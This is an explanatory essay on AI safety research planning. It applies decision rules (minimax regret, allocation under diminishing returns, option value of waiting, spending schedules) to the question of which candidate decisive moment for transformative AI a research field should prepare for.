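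A less conservative alternative uses *regret*, which is how much less an option achieves in a scenario than the best option would have. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table below, all the work is ready by month 9, each specific project achieves 1 in its target scenario, and the robust project achieves 0.2 in every scenario.

| Project | If A is decisive | If B is decisive | If C is decisive | Largest regret |
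|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Aimed at A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aimed at B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aimed at C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under both rules, the robust project beats any single specific one, and would still do so if its effect were only 0.01. By expected value, the project aimed at B is twice as good as the robust one. Someone who ignores probabilities will therefore sometimes choose very weak robust work.

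The standard objection to such rules is that they let unlikely scenarios determine the choice. For example, suppose there were a fourth candidate, D, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive. A project aimed at D would achieve 1.5 there and nothing elsewhere, and no other project would help at D. The largest regret would then be 1 for the project aimed at D and 1.5 for every other project. The minimax regret rule would therefore select the project for D, which has an expected value of 0.0015, even if the robust project would achieve 0.9 at A, B and C.

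A defender of the rule could leave D off the list as too implausible, but that requires a judgement about probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

A team can use probabilities for some of the uncertainty and regret for the rest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each climate-economic model, then uses minimax regret to compare policies across models that experts can't agree on. A safety team could treat rival forecasters the way the paper treats rival models. Suppose one forecaster gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The largest regret is 0.5 for a project aimed at A or C, 0.3 for one aimed at B, and 0.6 − g for the robust project, where g is what robust work achieves. Robust work is now the best choice if g is more than 0.3. Adding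 a candidate that both forecasters give a one-in-a-thousand chance would change almost nothing in this comparison.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that is broader than any of these rules. Analysts use computers to test a strategy against many plausible futures and find the conditions in which it fails. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well across those futures rather than trying to predict which one will happen.

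A planner can use the break-even rule without settling on exact probabilities. If robust work has 70% of the effect of specific work, it is the better choice unless one candidate holds more than 70% of the reachable weight. For work ready in month 9, neither forecaster gives any candidate that much, so the team can choose robust work without deciding whom to believe. For work ready in month 18, the first forecaster gives B 75% of the reachable weight, which favours work aimed at B, while the second gives C 67%, which still favours robust work. The team then needs better evidence on whether B is more likely than C, and more evidence about A wouldn't affect the choice.

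## Should research effort be divided among the candidate moments?

A field with many researchers can hedge. In the running example, it could put some people on A, some on B and some on C, so that part of its work helps whichever of them proves decisive. Investors hedge because they dislike risk. Even a field that cares only about its expected impact has reason to hedge, because the hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the tenth.

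With diminishing returns, each researcher-year added to B lowers the value of the next one, until work on A or C is worth more. If returns didn't diminish and leverage were equal, a researcher-year would be worth 0.4 on B and 0.3 on either A or C, however many people were already working on B, so the whole field should work on B.

Hedging makes sense only where the candidates call for different work. Cotton-Barratt makes this point in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (2015) about any uncertainty that a person isn't trying to change. It matters if different answers would lead them to choose different work, as with timelines of 5 and 50 years. If AI is coming soon, he writes, researchers may have to guess what kind it will be and solve the problem only for that kind. If it is coming later, persuading more people to take up safety careers may do more good. He suggests that a portfolio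 of separate efforts could be better than neglecting one scenario or looking for a single strategy that handles both well.

### The allocation rule

Assume that returns are logarithmic, and let w be a candidate's scenario weight and x the total work on its problem. The next unit of work is then worth w/x. If w/x is higher for A than for B, moving a researcher from B to A raises the expected value, so the best division makes w/x the same for every candidate. From a standing start, this gives the *allocation rule*:

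candidate's share of the work = candidate's weight / total weight of all candidates

In the running example with equal leverage, a field with 100 researcher-years should put 30 into A, 40 into B and 30 into C. The last researcher-year on each is then worth 0.01.

The weights in this rule must leave out the part of leverage that comes from how few people would have worked on a scenario before its deadline, because the logarithmic curve already accounts for it. The weights calculated earlier for the running example included it, which is partly why they favoured A. Each weight in this rule is therefore the scenario's probability multiplied by how relevant today's work would be and by how much success would be worth.

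If returns diminish more slowly, the field should concentrate its effort more. For example, if the value of the next unit of work is inversely proportional to the square root of the work already done, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives B 47% and A and C 26% each.

### When some of the work has already been done

Suppose people have already spent 10 researcher-years on A, 40 on B and 10 on C (all numbers here are illustrative). The next researcher-year is worth 0.3/10 = 0.03 on A or C but only 0.4/40 = 0.01 on B, so it should go to A or C, even though B is the moment most likely to be decisive.

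B should receive no new work until the next researcher-year on either A or C is worth no more than 0.01. That happens when A and C each have 30 researcher-years, since 0.3/30 = 0.01, so the first 40 new researcher-years all go to A and C. After that, the field should divide further work among A, B and C in the proportions 30, 40 and 30.

| New researcher-years | Total on A | Total on B | Total on C | Value of the next one on A or C | Value of the next one on B |
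|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 48 | 64 | 48 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Suppose each problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example of logarithmic returns. The best division of the 40 new researcher-years adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance that people will have solved the right problem by the decisive moment. Dividing them by probability and ignoring past work adds 8.8 points. Putting them all into A adds 7.0, and putting them all into B adds 4.0. A rough division therefore loses little of the possible gain, while putting everything into B, the most likely candidate, loses more than half.

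The order of priorities is also fairly stable. With square-root returns, A and C still come first, but B starts to receive work after 25 new researcher-years instead of 40.

Other people's future work matters as much as their past work. Suppose others will add five researcher-years a year to each problem. Without the planner's help, A will have 15 researcher-years by its deadline, B will have 52.5 by its own, and C will have 35. C is then no longer as neglected as A, so the first 20 new researcher-years should all go to A. But A's deadline is a year away, so the planner would need 20 people who could start at once.

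The same calculation can include robust work. If a unit of robust work adds a fraction g of a unit to all three problems, it is worth g × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.07g at the starting totals, compared with 0.03 for specific work on A. Robust work is better if g is more than 43%. Once the field has balanced its effort, the threshold falls to a third, because no candidate is more neglected than the others.

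### Reasons to concentrate

Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose a new programme on A or C is useless until it receives 25 new researcher-years. If the field divides its 40 evenly between them, both fail. It would do better to drop one, put about 29 researcher-years into the other and spend the remaining 11 on B, where the existing programme is already big enough to build on. This split adds 7.3 percentage points. With 50 new researcher-years, the field could support both new programmes.

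Returns can also increase for a while, as they do near the bottom of the S-shaped success curve. Suppose that x researcher-years on a problem give a success chance of x² / (x² + 1,600), and that a field can work on either or both of two new problems, each with a 0.3 chance of being the one that matters. With 40 researcher-years, it can have a 50% chance of solving one problem or a 20% chance of solving each. Concentrating gives an overall chance of 15%, and dividing gives 12%. With 80 researcher-years, dividing is better, at 30% compared with 24%. The two strategies are equally good at about 57 researcher-years. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one candidate even if a larger field with the same probability estimates would be right to work on several.

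Personal fit is another reason to divide effort. At the starting totals, a researcher-year is worth three times as much on A as on B. Someone who would get more than three times as much done on B as on A should still work on B. As the field moves towards the best division, this ratio falls to 1, and people can choose the problem they are best at.

### One researcher is not a field

The allocation rule applies to a field's total effort, and individual researchers need not divide their own time in the same way. If one person spends a year on A, A's total rises from 10 to 11 researcher-years, and the value of the next researcher-year there falls from 0.030 to 0.027. That is still far above the 0.010 for B. The person would gain nothing by moving some of their time to B, and would lose time learning a second subject. A field can hedge by having its members specialise in different moments.

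This depends on people knowing what others plan to do. If 40 people each learn that A is neglected and all move there for a year, the field gains 7.0 percentage points instead of 9.5. A funder that pays for a large part of the field has to plan for the field as a whole, since its own grants change which problem is most neglected. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks funders, career advisers and community builders to consider the whole portfolio. He also says it is hard to know what the portfolio currently contains, which makes the rule difficult to apply.

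### Hedging against early AI or betting on it

Ord recommends giving the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He calls this hedging and strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more of it. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible timeline is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

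His advice to people who already work on making AI go well is different. He thinks they already hedge strongly and may even have started to bet on early arrival, that is, to act as if it will happen. He isn't sure of this, but he thinks they probably undervalue projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, doing foundational research or training students.

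A field can spend most of its time on early scenarios without betting on them. Suppose the field in the running example starts from nothing and has a constant number of staff. If it can postpone work on later candidates without any loss, the best plan under the logarithmic model is to work only on A until month 12, only on B until month 30 and only on C after that. During the first year, the field would seem to have bet everything on A, even though it would still have 30 months left for C.

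The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the work for late scenarios can wait. Forethought notes that postponing some of it has drawbacks. Its examples of work that is most valuable on longer timelines include supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may later reach more powerful ones, and helping to develop a strong AI safety community in China. If C's problem takes 48 months of sequential steps, the field must start on it by month 12, however urgent B is.

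Where work can't wait, the allocation rule gives a rough test of whether a field is hedging or betting. Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Under that estimate, a field that puts 80% of its effort into those five years is acting as if work there had 16 times as much leverage, leaving aside how many people work on each scenario. Under Greenblatt's estimate of 50% for the full automation of AI research, the same division implies only four times as much leverage. That is easier to believe, so the same portfolio could be a reasonable hedge under Greenblatt's estimate and a bet under Ord's.

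Ord's experience illustrates the case for slow projects. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, because he thought powerful AI might arrive too soon for it to matter. There turned out to be enough time, and many people working on those risks have told him the book inspired them. He then decided it was too late to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, since the one-in-five risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only about a fifth.

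Ord also describes how much slow projects can grow. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. His examples are all successes, so they are good evidence that slow projects can be worth the risk, but they don't show how often that happens.

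Ord says that the scarcity of people working on AI safety and governance today also favours quick projects, and can matter more than the risk that a slow project will miss the deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that this scarcity doubles the value of a quick project that someone could do instead of a book. Before adjusting for scarcity or lateness, the book would then have to be worth 2.5 times as much as the quick project (2 / 0.8 = 2.5), rather than 1.25 times.

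### Wanting to have made a difference

In the running example, someone who works only on C has a 70% chance of having chosen the wrong moment. If they divide their time among A, B and C, they are sure to do at least a little for the right one. People can find this reassuring even when it lowers their expected impact. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who aims to make the world better should not give in to this wish for reassurance.

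Greaves and colleagues' first example is a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 and two charities to choose from. He thinks that one is slightly better in expectation and that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money may reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to about 25%, but it also reduces his expected impact. Greaves and colleagues argue that a wish to avoid risk explains splitting only if he dislikes risk in the difference he makes himself. Disliking risk in how the world turns out doesn't give him the same reason to split.

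They then show what can happen when several people think this way. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both want to be sure of saving someone, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

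Suppose that exactly one of two equally likely candidate moments will be decisive, and that two researchers each have a year to work. Each can specialise in one candidate or divide their time equally between both, losing a little time to switching. If they specialise in different candidates, one of them will have worked on the wrong problem, but the field is certain to have a full year of work on the right one. If both divide their time, neither risks spending the whole year on the wrong problem, but the field is certain to have slightly less than a year of work on the right one.

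The wish can also lead a person working alone to a worse choice. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails if nobody acts. One option adds 10 in either case, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. The other adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. The second option is better for the world, because it gives the same chance of 10 and replaces an equal chance of 20 with one of 21. Economists say that it *stochastically dominates* the first. But someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose the first, because the second has an even chance of adding nothing. (The paper leaves the size of the bonus open; 21 uses a bonus of 1.)

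Greaves and colleagues accept that well-meaning people can fail together for other reasons. Two friends who both prefer curry may meet for pizza because each expects to find the other there, a problem that a phone call would solve. Two people who disagree about the facts may also each do what seems best and produce a result that is worse by both their standards. But if everyone maximises expected value with the same aims and the same probabilities, the best division of labour is always stable, because anyone who switched alone would produce a division that is no better. AI safety researchers often disagree about the probabilities, so they could divide their work badly even if none of them cared about personal credit.

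One reason for the wish is that a person may want their life to be meaningful, and may feel that years spent on the wrong candidate were a sacrifice for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable, but they doubt that it is coherent for someone who expects to find meaning in doing good. To them, helping the world as much as possible seems more meaningful than protecting one's own record. They leave open whether other moral considerations could justify the wish, and they admit that their argument from collective failure isn't conclusive.

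A defender could instead say that people know far more about their own effects than about the state of the whole world, so aiming for a reliable contribution is a sensible rule of thumb. That is a better argument for checking whether a project works at all than for splitting one's time between candidate moments, because the calculations above already include the chance that each candidate proves irrelevant. In practice, though, a researcher who would lose heart on a project that will probably prove irrelevant may do better work on something more certain, and that is a legitimate part of personal fit.

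Someone who consistently followed the wish to be certain of making a difference might not end up with a balanced set of safety projects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves said that a person who really wants this certainty should not work on preventing human extinction at all. The chance that one person's contribution decides whether humanity survives is minuscule.

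A group can be averse to risk in the difference its members make together without running into Rio and Renzo's problem. The paper makes this point but also raises the question of why the group should include only two people rather than everyone. In AI safety, this kind of caution would still let each researcher specialise in one candidate moment, as long as the field as a whole covered several.

People who are cautious about how the world turns out may have reason to divide effort unevenly. The paper describes Catalina, who can build relationships with two political parties before an election and will later be able to do good in proportion to her ties with the winner. She should cultivate both parties if she wants her influence to be predictable, but if she wants to avoid a bad outcome for the country, she may do better to cultivate only the party she expects to govern worse. Likewise, researchers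 who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes would put extra effort into the candidate moment they expect to go worst, provided that more work there could still help.

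## When is it worth waiting to learn which moment is decisive?

Researchers who don't know which moment will be decisive can divide their effort among the candidates or delay choosing until they know more. The gain from keeping the choice open is called *option value*. Economists first worked it out in the 1970s for decisions about wild land.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year are about projects that nobody can undo. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land now, or wait, learn what preserving it is worth, and then decide.

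Suppose, for illustration, that in the second period the land will be worth 60 if developed and either 0 or 100, with equal odds, if preserved. An owner who has to decide on today's information compares 60 with an average of 50 and develops. An owner who waits will develop if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turns out to be worth 100. That gives an average of 80, so the option value is 20. In general, it is

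E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the future values of the developed and the preserved land, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. In the example, the owner should develop now only if that brings in more than 20 extra during the first period.

Fisher shows that the theory of business investment in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book rests on the same formula. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. By waiting, the company loses a year's sales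 but avoids the chance of owning a factory worth less than it cost. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh that benefit and the company should build at once.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only under certain conditions, which the OECD lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that waiting is worthless unless the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

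### When delay can't be undone either

The landowner and the widget company can still do next year whatever they could have done this year, but a safety team often can't. If a candidate moment is twelve months away and a project takes nine, the team has to start within three months to finish in time. The *latest start date* is the date of the candidate moment minus the length of the project. If the team waits past that date, it irreversibly gives up the chance to finish the project before that moment.

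Pindyck notes that irreversibility affects a decision less when there is little time to delay, as with a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire. He says a company that must invest now or never should use the ordinary rule and invest if the project is worth more than it costs.

The value of waiting depends heavily on the length of the project, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. The deadline is equally likely to be month 12 or month 48, and a signal at month 6 reveals which. Specific work is worth 10 in the scenario it targets and nothing in the other, while robust work is worth 6 in both.

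| Plan | Projects take 3 months | Projects take 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Do robust work now | 6 | 6 |
| Guess a scenario and do its specific work now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the signal, then do the right specific work | 10 | 5 |
| Do the specific work for month 12, then the specific work for month 48 | 10 | 10 |

A team that can do only one project should wait to learn the deadline if each project takes three months, because it will still finish in month 9, in time for either deadline. If each project takes nine months, a team that waits will finish in month 15, too late if the deadline is month 12. Waiting is then worth no more than choosing the late scenario today, although it saves the team some pointless work if the deadline turns out to be early. In that case, it is better to do robust work, which is useful under either deadline.

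If the team can do two projects, the order matters more than the signal. It can start the early scenario's project at once, because that one can't be delayed, and then do the late one. The late project will be ready by month 18, thirty months before its deadline. The signal is still useful, because if it points to month 48, the team can drop the first project at month 6 and save three months.

Doing robust work first and then the late scenario's project would be worth 6 if the deadline is early. If the deadline is late, it would be worth 10 plus whatever the robust work adds to the specific work. This plan is better than doing both specific projects only if the robust work adds more than 4.

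There is more reason to wait when there are more candidate moments. In the running example, A, B and C fall in months 12, 30 and 60, projects still take nine months, the signal still arrives in month 6, and leverage is still equal. A team that can do only one project and waits for the signal misses A but chooses correctly between B and C, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Robust work done now is still worth 6. Waiting is better here because the team can still choose between B and C when the signal arrives, whereas with two scenarios the signal came too late to inform the only choice.

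These figures often overstate the value of waiting because they leave out errors in the signal and the time results take to mature. If the signal is right 80% of the time, a team with three-month projects that follows it gets 8. If it is right less than 60% of the time, the team would do better to ignore it and do robust work. If results mature on the twelve-month curve used earlier, a team with three-month projects gets 5.9 by waiting and 4.5 from robust work done now. The gain from waiting falls from 4 to 1.4 because the result of a team that waits has only three months to mature before the early deadline.

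A team can sometimes start work before choosing between projects. Suppose the two nine-month specific projects begin with the same four months of work, such as collecting data and building software. The team can do that work now, wait for the signal, and then spend five months completing the right project, finishing in month 11. It gets the full 10 with one project. This works whenever the projects share more than three months of initial work.

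### What long lead times do to the usual advice

Economists have found the same reversal in models of ordinary investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility that has to meet uncertain demand and pays for every unit it can't supply. When a new plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the utility wait longer and then build a bigger plant. When a plant takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers it makes the utility build slightly sooner and smaller. If the utility waited for demand to become clear, it could face years of shortages before the new plant was running.

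Unlike the utility, which can always build another plant, a safety team can't make up for missing a decisive moment. This difference strengthens the case for starting long projects early.

Competition can also reduce the option value of waiting, or remove it entirely. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) studies this effect in companies that gain from being first to invest and risk a rival moving before them. For a safety team, the risk is usually that the candidate moment will arrive before the team acts. But work on standards can involve actual rivals, since the first workable proposal may shape the rules and leave little room for a better one a year later.

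### Ord's reasons to delay and to start

Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk makes the strongest general case for waiting. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI wasn't the most important risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy was the better approach. She couldn't have known, but she would have achieved more by waiting until the problem was closer and easier to see. Ord called this nearsightedness, and he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

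Against this he set four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the benefit of turning it is larger the sooner someone does so.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree, a better-run organisation or political influence is useful for longer if it comes earlier.
- **Growth.** Some work produces more workers or more money. Ord guessed that an hour of movement building could lead to a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
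- **Serial depth.** Research that has to go through many stages in order needs an early start.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Nearsightedness affects money, influence and supporters least, because people can use them for whatever the last steps turn out to be. They correspond to the months of shared work in the signal example.

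Ord's advice depended on forecasts that have since changed. He cited a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers, so he was planning for a deadline 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away.

On Ord's current forecast, research postponed for five years keeps 80% of its expected value, so postponing it is better if today's version would be worth less than that. If nearsightedness still cut the value of today's version to a tenth, postponing would be far better. But the closer a candidate moment is, the more of the relevant technology already exists, and the less researchers gain by waiting for a clearer view. A test written now for models that people will train next year probably loses little value, whereas a treaty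 drafted now for the governments of 2040 may lose most of it.

Ord also saw a case for some early research on specific risks, if it shows whether a risk is credible, gives a field academic standing or helps attract people and funds. Researchers learn much of what they want to know about a problem by working on it, so a team that only waits may learn less than one that runs a small trial.

*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models someone with a deadline who can either act on a first idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative. An alternative takes time to turn into a solution, so finding one is worth less as the deadline approaches. If effort is no burden, the best plan is to explore first and return to the original idea if nothing turns up in time. If effort is a burden, an optimist with plenty of time does best to start with the original idea,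 which saves effort but lowers the overall chance of success. A tighter deadline can lead such a person to explore sooner.

In safety research, failure is far worse than spending a few months of salaries, so the version in which effort costs nothing is probably the better guide. It implies that a team should explore early and stop exploring once there would be no time to use what it found.

### Can the uncertainty clear in time?

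All of this assumes that a useful signal will come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers the uncertainty about transformative AI "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", so anyone who waits for certainty will be left with only the crudest responses.

The forecasts partly support him. A commenter under *Broad Timelines* points out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165. Both follow the evidence closely, and their intervals are still wide.

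But evidence has moved forecasts a great deal. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of the time left until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and that of Ege Erdil, a well-known forecaster with long timelines, has moved earlier, so their strong disagreement has narrowed somewhat. A team doesn't need certainty to change its choice either. In the signal example, evidence that is right a little more than 60% of the time is enough, provided it arrives before the latest start date.

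The harder problem is finding evidence that helps a team choose which moment to prepare for. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gathers the measurements that people followed this year, including Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, the growth of computing capacity and the price of AI chips. These mostly measure how fast AI is advancing, so they don't help with that choice.

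Evidence about which moment will be decisive would have to be specific. A legislature's timetable shows when a law is likely to be finalized, often months ahead. Measurements inside AI companies can show how much of their research still depends on people, if the companies let outsiders see them. A team would learn a lot from catching a model hiding an aim, but little from failing to catch one. So waiting makes most sense for a choice that depends on a law or on the automation of AI research, and least sense for one that depends on whether models can deceive their testers.

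People may keep arguing even when they have good measurements. Another commenter expects people to disagree for years about whether AI has become able to take over, and suggests more measurable milestones. Ord replies that people would need a second forecast to connect such a milestone to the date that matters. His example is AI that can replace 99% of today's remote jobs. People might keep the last few jobs for legal or personal reasons unrelated to when alignment has to be solved. A team that plans to wait could avoid some of this argument by writing down beforehand which observation would change its plan and the last date it could still act on that observation.

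An accident might provide the signal instead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a serious but survivable disaster wouldn't frighten developers into slowing down. In his model, two rivals race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it. Each rival would suffer the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deployed first or second, so the prospect of one gives neither a reason to hold back. The conclusion depends on those assumptions. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first, though in that model the players choose before the race has begun. Planners can reasonably hope to learn from a warning, but shouldn't count on it to give them more time.

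### Saving money as a way of waiting

A funder can wait by saving money instead of spending it now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model of this choice. Its forecasts and budgets date from October 2022, but the way its parts interact is still instructive.

A single funder controls all the money that its community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Spending has diminishing returns. With their main inputs, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Both stocks also decay: influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, while research loses about 3% a year. Together they determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder wants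 to maximise

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × exp(−d × t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate, usually 2% a year, for other disasters and anything else that might make the work useless. A computer then searches for the best spending plan. The table gives the approximate share of the money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

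| Difficulty of success | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending is at most about 3% a year, which is below the recommended rate in every case. The advantage over spending a constant 4% a year ranged from under 2%, for a hard problem with a late median, to 39%, for a medium one with an early median. The hard row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. The funder has to try to reach the steep part of the curve immediately if AGI is probably near, but has a better chance of reaching it by saving first if AGI is probably far off.

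The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A month later, they added a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them. In that simulation, the best schedule was to spend a steadier 4–6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research other people pay for. Saved money was also riskier than it looked. Of the $32.3 billion they counted for the whole effective altruism community, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication.

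The model has an optional "fire alarm", a warning that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. Otherwise, the funder learns nothing new about the date. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, the value of the best plan rises by 36% compared with no warning. If it comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, the value rises by 56%. These are relative gains, so a 36% rise would take a success figure of 0.30 to about 0.41.

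In their main results, a warning led the funder to spend more beforehand, even though it might seem a reason to save. This may be because, in the model's inputs, doubling the research budget after the warning adds only about 3.5% to the research done, as few people will have the access and knowledge to contribute. Having twice as much research already finished adds 23%, so a warning is most useful to people who have already done much of the work. The effect on spending isn't firm, since in the later simulation they expected that removing the warning would raise spending. Their model also has no false alarms, which real planners would have to worry about.

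Cook and Corlouer also asked when a funder who expects AGI soon should save for the less likely case that it comes late. The model recommended this only occasionally, under three conditions:

- The chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation that is achievable within a few decades.
- The discount rate is low.
- Influence either won't become much more expensive or doesn't matter much.

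In one example, the median date for AGI is 2030, the discount rate is 0.5%, and the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is only 0.1%. Someone nearly that pessimistic about early scenarios can be right to hold money back even when those scenarios are the most likely.

A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still bet on earlier AGI by spending heavily at first if research is a poor substitute for influence, and if influence fades quickly or will soon cost much more. Cook and Corlouer thought this bet deserved more study than the opposite one, because a funder can make it only while early AGI is still possible.

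## Does automated research make early human results worth less?

Another reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do the same work much faster. Some safety researchers expect most safety work to happen in *final crunch time*, the last months or years before the decisive moment, when AI systems may do much of the research. If they are right, the work people finish today will be small compared with what comes later.

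Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but concedes that the reasoning has a certain logic. Many campaigners for a pause in AI development seem to assume something similar. Most admit that a pause can't last forever, so buying time helps most if researchers will make faster progress later than now.

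Cheap AI labour is not the only reason to expect this. Researchers will be able to experiment on the models that need aligning instead of reasoning about systems nobody has built. More people may also join the field once the danger is obvious. If so, today's researchers would do the most good by preparing. They could get positions close to AI developers, learn the fields they will need, practise taking up new research tools quickly, and rehearse what they would do if a developer announced a breakthrough.

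A narrower worry is that people may be doing particular projects by hand too soon. This could be true of a project if early AI systems will be able to do most of it and nobody needs its result to use those systems safely. Both conditions matter because if AI can't do the work, there is no faster labour to wait for, and if people need the result to use early AI safely, it has to exist before those systems do. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, AI may soon be good at searching for explanations of a model's behaviour but worse at deciding what should count as a good explanation.

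This is a reason to shift some effort, but not to stop all work that AI might later do. Nobody predicts very reliably which tasks AI will take over first, and researchers who postpone every experiment may develop poor concepts, because experiments and concepts usually improve together.

### When other people's work speeds up

The gap formula shows how much automation can take away from an early result. In the running example, suppose a team finishes in month 10 and others would have finished in month 40. The team's result is in time for A, B and C, while the others' would be in time only for C, so the team contributes 0.7 of the result's value. Now suppose AI speeds the others up and they finish in month 26, before B. The team's contribution falls to 0.3, because only A falls between the two dates. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

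This assumes that AI speeds up safety research without making the candidate moments come sooner. If AI doubled the others' pace from month 12 on, their remaining 28 months of work would take 14, and they would finish in month 26. If AI also doubled the pace of everything leading to B and C, those moments would come in months 21 and 36. The others would again finish too late for B, and the team's contribution would return to 0.7.

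Automation therefore devalues early work only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the approach of the deadline. If B and C approach twice as fast, AI would have to make the others more than three times as fast for them to finish before B. If AI made them less than about 17% faster, they would finish after C too, and the early result would have its full value.

Some candidate moments may keep the same date however quickly AI improves. A legislature, for example, could keep to its timetable, so automation could devalue early work on a draft law more than early work on a training method. This would also require drafting to be the slow part, because faster drafting saves little time if the delay comes from negotiations between people.

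A commenter under Gietelink Oldenziel's post suggests three kinds of work to do before crunch time. The first is whatever people need in order to use AI researchers safely and productively. The second is work that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as policy and very conceptual questions. The third is problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can speed up, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical programme. In the running example, a result is worth 0.7 if automation won't bring it forward and 0.3 if it will, so a project whose result automation will bring forward is the better choice only if it is otherwise more than 2.3 times as valuable.

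### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

The crunch-time argument treats human and AI work as interchangeable. In what Gietelink Oldenziel calls the *additive model*, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, of which people do some and AI does more. Progress in this model depends only on the total, H + A, where H is human work and A is AI work.

In the *multiplicative model*, progress depends on H × A. People direct the AI's research and judge its results, much as a supervisor does with graduate students. How well they do this limits progress, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI.

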